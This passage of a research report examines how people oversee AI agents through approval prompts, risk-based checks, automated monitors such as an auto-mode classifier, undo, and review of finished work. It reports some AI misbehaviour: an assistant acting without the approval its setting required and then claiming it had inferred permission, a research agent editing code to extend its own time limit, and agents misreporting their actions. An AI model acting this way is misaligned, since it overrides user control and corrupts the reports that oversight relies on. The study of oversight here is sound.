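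Prompts don't always make users more trusting, though, as the privacy experiment by Zhang and colleagues showed. Nobody has tested whether approving a long run of harmless actions makes users more confident in the finished work. If it does, they might check the result less closely when they are also paying less attention to the prompts.

Even a user who reads every approval prompt may lack the information she needs. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents, mostly coding agents, that misused files or had flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sound decision (a few involved both). People are more likely to publish dramatic failures than minor ones, so these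 counts don't show how common either problem is.

According to Zhong and colleagues, users lack information because prompts show a command instead of its effects. For example, an agent might ask to build a program that uses a component containing a malicious script. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, but approving it also lets the script read the secret key that the user's computer uses to log in to other machines. Even a careful reader could not learn this from the prompt, but a list of the files the command would read or change might reveal it.

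Refusing a request can also achieve less than the user expects. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits he thought he had set. Agents normally try another method after a refusal, which is useful if the user objected only to one command. A user who objects to the goal itself, such as reading her passwords, needs a way to forbid every method of reaching it.

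Some agents may not ask when their settings imply that they will. When Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot, its permission settings had three choices for each tool: always allow, block, or "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and when they questioned it, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. A draft is harmless, and the product may have changed since the test. But the settings had no option to ask every time, and a user who relied on "Needs approval" would have had no reason to look for actions she hadn't approved.

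## Deciding which actions need the user's approval

If people stop reading prompts because there are too many, the obvious remedy is to ask less often. The agent can ask at intervals, ask only about risky actions, let an automatic check decide, or act first and offer an undo button. Each design reduces the number of prompts, but the user has to trust something else instead.

| Design | When the user decides | What she is trusting |
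|---|---|---|
| Ask at intervals | After every few steps | That no step between checks does lasting harm, and that she will spot an error several steps old |
| Ask by risk | Before actions that count as risky | Whoever or whatever sorts the actions |
| Automatic check | Rarely, mostly when the check keeps blocking the agent | The check's judgement of what is dangerous and what she has authorised |
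| Act and offer undo | Afterwards, if she sees a problem | Her own chance of noticing in time, and the undo itself |

### Asking at intervals

A simple, untested model illustrates what the best interval between checks depends on. Suppose the user checks every k steps. Let c be the time one check takes, p the chance that the agent makes an error at any given step, and r the time to redo a step.

Each check covers k steps, so checking costs c/k per step. When the agent makes an error, it has to redo everything from that step up to the check. That is k steps if the error came first in the block and one step if it came last, or (k + 1)/2 on average. If errors are rare enough that a block seldom contains two:

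cost per step ≈ c/k + p r (k + 1)/2

The first term falls as k grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two changes cancel out (c/k² = p r/2), which gives:

best k = √(2c / (p r))

With c = 20 seconds, p = 0.02 and r = 30 seconds, k is about 8. Checking every 8 steps takes about 5 seconds per step, compared with nearly 21 for checking every step. The exact interval matters little, since checking every 4 or every 16 steps adds only about a second per step.

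All this assumes that the user finds every error at the next check. If she catches only 20% of them, the best interval between checks depends on why she misses the rest.

If the user misses errors because she only glances at the work, every later check gives her another chance to catch them. An error survives four further checks on average, so the agent has to redo much more work. The best interval between checks shrinks to about 3 steps, and the added time triples to around 15 seconds per step. If she misses errors because nothing on the screen reveals them, checks help only with the 20% she can see. The best interval then grows to about 18 steps, and the other 80% get through however often she checks.

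If users miss most errors, designers shouldn't just add checks. For silent errors, it would be better to include more evidence in each check, such as a hotel room's refund terms. More frequent checks could also lower the share of errors users catch, as seems to happen with approval prompts.

### A tested model of when to check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a fuller model from watching how people supervise agents. Eight participants each gave agents five tasks, including booking a hotel, editing an image and playing Overcooked, a cooking video game. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When a result was wrong, most compared the final screen with what they wanted (confirming), went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake (diagnosing), told the agent how to fix it (correcting), and waited while it redid the rest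 (redoing).

The model assigns a time to each of these stages and a chance of success to each step. If the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j, the expected time to finish the task is:

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × R(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + R(m − 1)]

R(x) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step x. The sum covers every step m, from i + 1 to j, where the first error could be. If the first error is at step m, the user inspects steps i + 1 to m to find it, and the agent redoes steps m to j. A program works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected time.

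The schedule places checks closer together where the agent is more error-prone and farther apart where checking is slower. For a 16-step image edit with a 99% success rate per step, it has only one check, at the end. The simple formula gives a similar result, a check about every 14 steps.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end:

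| Task | Steps | Success rate per step | Time saved by the model's checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 16% |

On average, the model's checks reduced the time per task from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Extra checks shortened the task by about 29% when the agent made its error early and by about 2% when the error came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late.

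The average probably overstates the saving in ordinary use, because every run in this comparison contained an error. At the success rates in the table, about a third of tasks would finish without an error, and extra checks on those tasks only take time. More reliable agents would reduce the saving further. The study also didn't compare the model's schedule with asking the user at every step or asking according to risk.

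It also didn't test the assumption that a check reveals any error present. In 5 of the 40 runs with the first eight participants, people missed an error. Two of those runs were hotel bookings where it wasn't clear what counted as wrong.

People can also misjudge when they need to check an agent's work. Many participants considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, although the agent was least reliable there. Basing the schedule of checks on actual error rates may therefore annoy users on the tasks where they trust the agent too much. The schedule also needs up-to-date error rates, because one that was relaxed after months of good work would include too few checks if an update made the agent worse.

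The biggest problem with scheduling checks by time is that the agent can't fix every mistake by redoing a step. If the third of eight steps sends an email, it will already have gone out by the time the user checks. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

### Asking by risk

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to use risk to decide which actions need approval. Rules first block what the agent must never do, other rules then allow what is clearly safe, and the user decides on the rest. The sorting depends on whether the action can be undone and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents an agent interface in which a model applies a similar test to individual actions. The model requires approval when it is unsure or when an action is irreversible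 or potentially harmful, such as typing sensitive information into a website. An ordinary web search doesn't need approval.

Sorting actions is difficult because the same kind of action can be harmless or disastrous. A single click can confirm a destructive operation, as *Securing Computer-Use Agents* points out, and "delete" can mean moving a file to the trash or erasing it permanently. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 agent tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. Their draft ratings disagreed with the tools' own labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. A reviewer working with AI help settled on 148 ratings, of which only 75 matched theirs.

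Leaving the decision to the agent's own judgement is riskier still. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios involving files, calendars, purchases and messages. In one test, the models saw a proposed action and chose whether to go ahead or ask first. In another, they did the task themselves with simulated tools. All ten asked less often when doing the task than when judging a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

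The two tests differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show what caused the drop. For example, the models doing the task didn't see a proposed action or a reminder about permission. But the experiment does show that an agent saying it would ask the user before deleting something is poor evidence that it will ask.

The models chose to go ahead less often when an action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to their choices, though that visibility may be part of what upset the students whose agent emailed a professor without showing them the message.

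Explicit rules worked much better. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy, they decided when to ask with 97% to 100% accuracy. An instruction like "ask before every payment" is therefore more reliable than "ask before anything important".

Users may approve unnecessary actions even when a system flags all of them for review. In Yan's experiment, a third group of 44 people had an automatic reviewer that let 8 of the agent's 18 actions through and asked about the other 10, including all 7 unnecessary ones. Participants still approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% among people who had to decide on every action. Asking about fewer actions didn't make people more selective, though even the 18 prompts in the comparison group may be too few for fatigue to matter much.

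The group that set standing rules mostly postponed deciding which actions to allow. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. For private information, "never" would have blocked two unnecessary actions and no necessary ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Yan argues that "ask" can look like a cautious compromise when it decides nothing, and suggests showing users examples of the resulting prompts before they choose it.

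### Acting first and offering undo

The idea of letting software act without asking first is older than AI agents. In *How to Ask For Permission*, Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012) proposed that phones let apps do this if the user could easily reverse the action or if abuse would be merely annoying. For example, the phone would show which app had changed the wallpaper and offer to change it back. This would save people's attention for severe consequences. Of 83 phone permissions, 55% qualified for use without asking, and only 22% needed a dialog or a warning at installation.

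For the remaining 23%, Felt and colleagues made approval part of the task. An app could write a text message, but the user would press "send". An agent that leaves an email as a draft works the same way, and gives the user a reason to read the email that a permission prompt doesn't.

For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown before the agent acts, during which the user can cancel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a log with an undo button beside each reversible action. When an action can't be undone, the guide says the interface should make this clear and offer the best alternative, such as a follow-up email.

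An undo button may not reverse everything an agent's action caused. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that reverting a file on the user's computer doesn't retract a version the agent has already released. Designers should therefore describe what undo will and won't reverse. In tests with files, databases and browsers, Waghmare and Sufi found that recovery depended on what the software had saved beforehand and what had changed since. Restoring yesterday's calendar, for example, could erase an appointment the user added this morning. Many agent systems may have no undo at all. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back mistakes in only 27 of 435 works, and a way to reverse outside effects such as payments in even fewer.

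Undo also depends on the user noticing the mistake. If the agent books a refundable room for the wrong week and she doesn't notice before the cancellation deadline, she loses the full price. An approval prompt at least shows her the action, whereas with an undo button she has to find the mistake herself. Undo therefore suits visible mistakes, such as a changed wallpaper or a missing file, but not silent ones.

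### Letting an automatic check decide

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a check by a second AI model. Anthropic describes three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and actions the user has allowed with a narrow rule go ahead without a check. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because developers can review them later through version control. The second model checks almost everything else, including commands and changes outside the project.

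The check is given the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A fast first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass re-examines what the first one blocked. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through.

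In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some proposed code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Users of auto mode are therefore trusting the check to interpret their requests correctly as well as to detect danger.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

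Auto mode began as an opt-in preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would become the default, and from 14 August new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in it unless the user or an administrator had set a different mode. On 22 October, the company said that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps the next week, on the same plans. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Since so many people now use auto mode without having chosen it, the number of users is a poor measure of how many trust it.

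### Comparing harm in real sessions

Besides the experiment in which 1,053 testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the check did, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, and the account holders had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm meant harm roughly as bad as deleting rows from a live database, or worse.

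Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This is useful evidence because the work was real, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which involved severe harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally harmful. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out or calculate how precise the percentages are.

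Users also chose whether to turn on auto mode, which was still optional at the time, and those who did may have been more experienced or used it for safer work. The grading model could have made mistakes too, particularly about what a user had "explicitly" requested. If people write fuller instructions when they expect to leave an agent alone, more of what it does will count as requested.

Many people who use Claude Code with "manual approval" don't approve every command themselves, because they have standing rules that let some through without a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so some of the gap may come from removing bad rules, which a designer could do without an automatic check.

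### More attention or blanket trust?

The case for asking less is that the remaining prompts become worth reading. Take the earlier coding agent, which needs approval for 60 actions each afternoon, one in 500 of them dangerous. Suppose a filter refers 90% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the harmless ones to the user. She now gets about 3 prompts an afternoon, and about one in 29 is dangerous. The share of dangerous actions stopped is:

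overall catch rate = share the filter refers × share the user then rejects

If the filter shows the user 90% of the dangerous actions and she rejects 60% of those, 54% are stopped. The testers caught only 13.6% when asked about every action, so the filter would help someone like them if she now rejected more than about 15% of the dangerous actions she saw. But someone who already catches 90% by reading every prompt would have to reject every dangerous action she saw to do as well as before. Yan's results are a reason not to assume that fewer prompts will make people more careful, even if they feel more in control, as people did in the privacy experiment when the agent asked only about risky messages.

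In auto mode, the user seldom sees even the flagged actions. Her oversight may well improve if she spends some of the time she saves reviewing plans and finished work, but it may get worse if she takes the absence of prompts as a sign that nothing is wrong.

That inference would be wrong because the check looks for actions that are dangerous or that go beyond what the user authorised, not for bad work. A similar check on the booking agent could stop it from emailing her passport to a stranger but would probably let it book the wrong dates, since she did ask for a booking. Edits inside a project don't reach Claude Code's check at all, so even well-founded trust in the check is no reason to trust the code.

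Even justified trust can cancel out the safety gain if it leads people to delegate much more. With prompts, a user like the testers lets through about 86% of dangerous actions, while an earlier version of the check let through 17%. If she then gives the agent five times as much similar work, about as many dangerous actions get through as before. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets agents work unattended for longer, and says that developers at its business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. That is far less than five times as much, but the number of changes doesn't measure how many actions the agents took or how closely anyone reviewed the results.

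A company could test whether users trust auto mode's check to catch errors it isn't meant to catch. It could randomly assign users to manual approval or auto mode, then plant such errors in the finished work. If users in auto mode missed more of them, the check would be making them less careful about errors it doesn't cover.

Users can choose different oversight designs for different actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and in auto mode they can keep prompts for the actions they care about most. Claude Code applies a user's own "deny" and "ask" rules before the automatic check, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*. OpenAI's Codex was less flexible when Michael and Roesner tested it in mid-2026. Its automatic review covered either every tool in a session or none, so a user couldn't leave file edits to the reviewer while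 approving email actions herself.

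## Showing users what the agent does while it works

When an agent asks for approval less often, users learn about work in progress mainly by watching a live view. They tend to trust the agent more when it looks busy or its steps look sensible, and less when they see a mistake or an unexpected move. These changes in trust don't always match how reliable the agent is.

An event in the live view is evidence about the result only if it is more common in runs that succeed than in runs that fail, or the reverse. Bayes' rule gives the change in trust that it justifies:

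odds of success afterwards = odds before × (share of successful runs with the event ÷ share of failed runs with the event)

The booking agent gets 60% of multi-city itineraries right, so the odds of success start at 1.5 to 1. The shares below are invented to show how the rule works:

| What the user sees | Successful runs | Failed runs | Justified trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent searches a dozen sites | 95% | 95% | 60% |
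| It opens the fare rules before paying | 90% | 30% | 82% |
| It goes back and changes the dates | 30% | 60% | 43% |

In this example, a user who trusts the agent more because it searched a dozen sites is responding to its effort, which doesn't indicate whether the booking is right.

### Seeing effort

People valued visible effort in software long before AI agents. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, built a simulated travel website. In the first experiment, some of the 266 participants saw only a progress bar while they waited for search results. Others also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Everyone got the same flights at the same prices, but those who watched the search rated the service 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the progress bar.

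In a second experiment, 118 people tried one site that gave instant results and another that made them wait. About 62% preferred the slower site if it showed its work. Without that display, 42% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 23% after a minute.

The ratings covered quality, willingness to pay and similar questions, so they measured perceived value rather than trust. Buell and Norton also varied how much work the site did by having it search either 3 or 36 other sites. Showing the search raised ratings, but the number of sites made no significant difference to them. However, the increase was 0.69 points with 36 sites and 0.21 with 3, and an experiment with 116 people could easily have missed a real difference between these increases.

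Showing a service's work lowered its ratings when people disliked the result. On a simulated dating site, people who watched a 15-second search and then saw an attractive match rated the service 4.06, compared with 3.05 for those who saw a progress bar. When the match was unattractive, people who watched the search rated the service 2.47, compared with 3.23 for those who saw the progress bar.

Those users could judge the result by looking at a photo. If an agent books a non-refundable room by mistake, the booking can still look good to the traveller, so seeing the agent's effort would probably raise her trust in it as much as in a correct booking.

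Some displays of effort contain useful facts. In an Apple study by Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, one participant said that watching the agent scroll through holiday rentals would reveal that it had looked at only six. A line such as "6 of 48 rentals checked" would give the user the same fact without making her watch.

### Seeing a process that looks right

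Explaining a process can restore trust after a disappointing result, but more explanation isn't always better. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 people in an online course whose classmates graded their essays. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to correct for harsh or lenient graders. One group saw only the final grade, another also read how the adjustment worked, and a third also saw each classmate's grade and how the algorithm had changed it.

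Overall, the amount of information made no significant difference to trust. But among people who got a lower grade than they expected, average trust on a scale from 0 to 6 was 3.02 with the grade alone, 3.72 with the explanation and 2.77 with all the information. People who got roughly the grade they expected showed no such pattern. The evidence here that transparency raises trust up to a point therefore comes only from disappointed users, a subset of groups that were already small. Kizilcec also didn't vary how accurate the grades were, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation made trust better calibrated.

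Users can better judge an agent's process when they know how they would do the task themselves. Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh describe such a case from their fieldwork for Data & Society at a computational biology laboratory. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory's method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the test.

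The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps after the run. The shortcut was a good reason to trust the agent less, even though the number was right, because the next fly the agent picks may not be typical. Users can learn just as much from seeing that the agent's method matches their own, provided they notice any missing steps.

People often don't notice when an AI model's written reasoning leaves out a step. In an experiment reported in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants missed this kind of error and still reported high trust or agreement in 42% of cases where the model's conclusion was correct and 35% where it was wrong. For contradictions and invented facts, the figures were between 9% and 14%. Omissions may be harder to spot because the remaining steps can still look coherent. The experiment tested reasoning text rather than an agent's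 actions, and it didn't compare familiar methods with unfamiliar ones.

Making reasoning easier to read doesn't solve this problem. According to research summarised in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (2026), highlighting parts of a model's reasoning can help people recognise correct answers but can also make wrong answers persuasive. Another study it cites found that people gave higher ratings but performed no better.

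For the Lisbon trip, a live view that shows a search, a room and a payment may look complete even if the agent never opened the refund terms. The interface could show the omission with a line such as "Refund terms: not checked".

### When a shopping assistant acts instead of recommending

*When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026), an eye-tracking study, is the clearest experiment on showing users an agent's actions as they happen. The analysis covers 72 people who each did three short tasks in a simulated online shop, with no real payment. In some tasks the assistant only recommended products and options. In others it added items to the cart, applied coupons and chose the shipping, and the participant could undo or edit what it did. Half the participants saw only brief statements of what the assistant was recommending or doing. The rest also saw a preview of the action and a short reason for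 it.

When the assistant gave brief statements, letting it act rather than only recommend saved about 26 seconds on tasks that otherwise took about three minutes. But participants trusted it less (by 0.35 points on a five-point scale) and felt less in control (by 0.61 points).

When the assistant gave previews and reasons, however, people trusted it about 0.6 points more when it acted than when it recommended, and felt about equally in control either way. They still felt more uneasy when it acted. This unease seems to come partly from having something act on one's behalf, which an explanation doesn't change.

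Reliance changed less than trust did. Participants had about three times the odds of reversing at least one of the assistant's choices when it acted, and previews and reasons did not reliably reduce this. Participants may have reversed some choices as a matter of taste, so the reversals don't measure how many errors they caught.

The eye tracker recorded where people looked:

- Previews and reasons drew more of their gaze to the chat, especially when the assistant acted.
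- After the assistant acted, people who had seen a preview and reason looked at the updated cart or controls about a third of a second sooner.
- But they also looked back and forth between the chat and the controls about 30% less often when the assistant acted.

The researchers interpret this as more efficient checking. It could also mean that people read the assistant's account and checked it against the cart less often. The assistant's reliability did not vary between conditions, so the experiment can't show which interpretation is right.

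The study also can't show whether the extra trust was warranted. When the assistant acted, previews and reasons raised trust by about 1.5 points, although it shopped equally well without them. This increase could have corrected undertrust or created overtrust. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports an average of 5.18 on a scale that ends at 5.

### Seeing mistakes and unexpected moves

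A visible mistake is usually better evidence about an agent than visible effort. Comments from two participants in *ReUseIt* (2025) suggest that trust can collapse when a web agent misreports its own behaviour. That loss of trust is justified, because a user who can't believe the agent's account of one step has less reason to believe its account of the others.

Visible hesitation is harder to interpret. *ReTrace* (2025) tested different ways to display a model's reasoning, and some participants became more doubtful after seeing the model repeatedly check itself. They still judged 16 or 17 of 18 answers correctly with every display, but the questions were easy, so this is weak evidence about harder ones. An agent that rereads the hotel's refund terms may be confused or careful, and a user who always treats rechecking as a bad sign will undertrust careful agents.

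An agent's unexpected actions can reveal serious problems. Passi and Singh describe how a research agent from the company Sakana AI exceeded the time limit on its experiments, then tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. But an action can also surprise a user because the agent works differently from a person. A user who stops the agent at every surprise will catch some errors but also interrupt some good work.

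Participants used roughly that strategy in a study of manipulative websites. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 mock websites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that pushes people towards a choice against their interests. One site preselected a box that shared the user's data, and another hid important terms. The 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching pre-recorded videos instead of live runs. They could pause a video, let it play to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement.

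Tang and colleagues write that supervision reduced the effect of the dark patterns in 14 of 16 tasks, but their results table shows improvement in 10, perfect scores with or without supervision in 4, and worse results with supervision in 2. Each rate comes from about 11 people, so one person can change it by about 9 percentage points.

Operator may also deserve much of the credit. When the researchers tested it alone, it avoided the trick in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other 5. Averaging the rates separately for those tasks gives:

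| Tasks | Avoided the trick working alone | Avoided it supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that Operator handled by itself | 90% | 98% |
| The 5 where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 | 72% | 85% |

In the first group, people could do well by not intervening with Operator. The second group tests their judgement better, and there they still fell for the trick nearly half the time. Because the comparison is with people working alone rather than Operator working alone, it can't show how much supervision added.

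Participants often stopped a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This protected some people who hadn't recognised the website's trick. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of the tasks they did alone. Every website contained a trick, so the study can't show how often the same caution would have stopped harmless tasks.

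The display made supervision harder. It put Operator's written account beside a view of the website. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice. Several looked only at the product it selected, and one of them said, "I did not even see other ones."

### What live monitoring demands

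Passi and Singh's four requirements for oversight (knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention) are especially hard to meet while an agent is working. Another task from their fieldwork shows what each requirement involves. An agent had to label video of walking flies to mark when each leg was on the ground or in the air.

The lead researcher knew that a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he could check the agent's work on a simple graph with one line for each leg, without following every command. If the lines didn't alternate, something had already gone wrong, and he could intervene before the agent used bad data in later steps, but only if he had enough control to stop or redirect it. The team didn't watch agents continuously and mostly examined their outputs and records after each run.

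Even that graph couldn't show every error. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so if an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one video frame while the graph still looks right. An expert with a well-chosen view can therefore miss an error like this, and most users have neither the expertise nor the graph.

Many users see an agent's work as a fast-moving log. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. Ten said they often watch an agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped an agent after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the logs illegible. One without a technical background couldn't evaluate the agent's work at all and said, "I basically trust it." Showing that person more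 of the same log would not give them a better reason to trust or distrust the agent.

Watching also uses up the time that delegation should save. Suppose the booking agent takes 15 minutes and the user's time is worth €30 an hour, so watching the whole booking costs €7.50. In the earlier example, a user who catches 60% of errors prevents an average loss of €3.60 by checking a holiday flight. Catching every error would prevent an average loss of €6, so watching wouldn't be worthwhile even if it helped her catch them all.

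Participants in the Apple study reached a similar conclusion. Cheng and colleagues gave 20 employees of a large technology company tasks on a holiday rental site or an online shop. A researcher secretly played the agent and sometimes got stuck, chose the wrong option, or was about to spend money or contact someone. Participants wanted to be able to see the agent's actions, particularly where its cursor was, but generally said they wouldn't watch everything it did in everyday use.

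What they wanted to see depended on the task:

| Situation | What participants tended to want |
|---|---|
| Low-risk task with a clear goal | Progress in the background and a short summary at the end |
| The agent has to choose something the user didn't specify | The options and the agent's reasoning |
| Unfamiliar website or process | Intermediate steps, explanations and pauses |
| Payment or contact with another person | A warning and a request for permission |
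| The agent changes its plan | What changed and why |

People who already knew something about such agents expressed these preferences in a staged session. The preferences show what users would find helpful, but not which view would help them catch the most errors.

### Choosing the detail, timing and alerts

Passi and Singh recommend transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive". They cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them would take half an hour at 240 words a minute. A live view should begin with a few facts that distinguish good runs from bad ones, such as the dates, total price and refund terms, and let the user open the rest.

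Where possible, the facts shown to users should come from the website rather than from the agent's account of what it did, which may be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. *ReUseIt* recommends comparing an agent's claims with screenshots and changes on the page, then flagging any mismatch. If the agent reports a refundable booking but the hotel's page lists it as non-refundable, the user should see both.

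Where the information appears also matters. Tang and colleagues suggest putting highlights and brief status messages on the webpage so users don't have to divide their attention between two panels, but they didn't test this design. A second panel can still help if it saves the user some reading. Pu and colleagues built one that picks out decisions the agent has made without being asked, and tested it with 16 people. Participants felt more involved and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but they also reported a higher mental workload. Suggestions about the agent's current step worked better than those about steps too far ahead.

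A preview is most useful just before an action that matters, when the user can still change it. The shopping experiment supports adding a short reason to the preview, at least for making users comfortable. For a long task, the interface can show progress and expected duration so that the user knows when to come back. Some people in the Apple study suggested that an agent could detect whether the user was present, then ask more questions if they were and make low-risk decisions alone if they weren't. They still wanted the agent to wait for permission before risky actions, however long the user was away.

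Users who look away need alerts, since a stop button can't help someone who doesn't know there is a problem. One participant in Apple's study called the button "definitely not enough" for that reason. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) recommends flagging steps that are uncertain or have a large impact. Impact is probably the safer trigger, because alerts based on the agent's uncertainty will miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

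Too many false alarms could teach users to ignore alerts, as repeated approval prompts seem to do. Suppose the interface sends an alert whenever the booking agent goes back and changes the dates, which happens in 60% of failed runs and 30% of successful ones. On multi-city itineraries, where 40% of bookings fail, 57% of the alerts would point to a real failure, so they are worth sending. On simple return flights, where 2% fail, only about 4% would, so the alerts would mostly be a nuisance.

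## Helping users check finished work

Users who weren't watching an agent, or who missed an alert, have to judge its work after it finishes. They usually have the result, the agent's short report on its work, and the trace. Any of these can reveal an error, but they can also look much the same whether the work is right or wrong.

### A plausible answer to a simple question

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI, which displays the agent's steps, screenshots and a final summary. One task was to work out how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits in a year.

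Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task produced a wrong answer. Most often, in six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents have their own prices. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

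An example shows why these errors are hard to see. Suppose a day ticket costs $40 for an adult and $30 for the five-year-old, the two-year-old gets in free, and passes for the whole family cost $250.

| Ticket prices the agent uses | Cost of four visits | Saving with passes |
|---|---|---|
| The correct ones ($40 and $30) | $440 | $190 |
| A guess of $20 for the child | $400 | $150 |
| Residents' prices ($30 and $20) | $320 | $70 |

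All three savings are plausible, and the arithmetic is right each time. To catch the guess, the user has to ask where the $20 came from. If she lives in Washington and the agent used the standard prices, she can catch the mistake only if she knows about a discount that the answer doesn't mention.

The other two tasks went better. One of nine attempts to order a pizza failed, as did five of ten attempts to collect a website's tuna appetizers. In the failed pizza order, the log showed three items added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

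These counts describe what the agent and user achieved together, so they don't measure how often users caught errors. They show that noticing a problem isn't always enough. Three participants had doubts about how the agent was working but decided not to check. One of them saw that it wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Why a sensible process is convincing

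For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared three kinds of summary by hand and asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, to judge finished answers. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation design gave a short justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. The third design listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, along with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could always see the full trace too.

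| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

The list did best, but the evidence for this is weak. The 95% intervals for wrong answers overlap, at about 22% to 59% for the flowchart and 45% to 81% for the list. Each design also had its own set of tasks, with only two wrong answers per set, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Participants also took about a third longer with the list, so some of its advantage may come from the extra time.

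Six of the 12 participants accepted a wrong answer and explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

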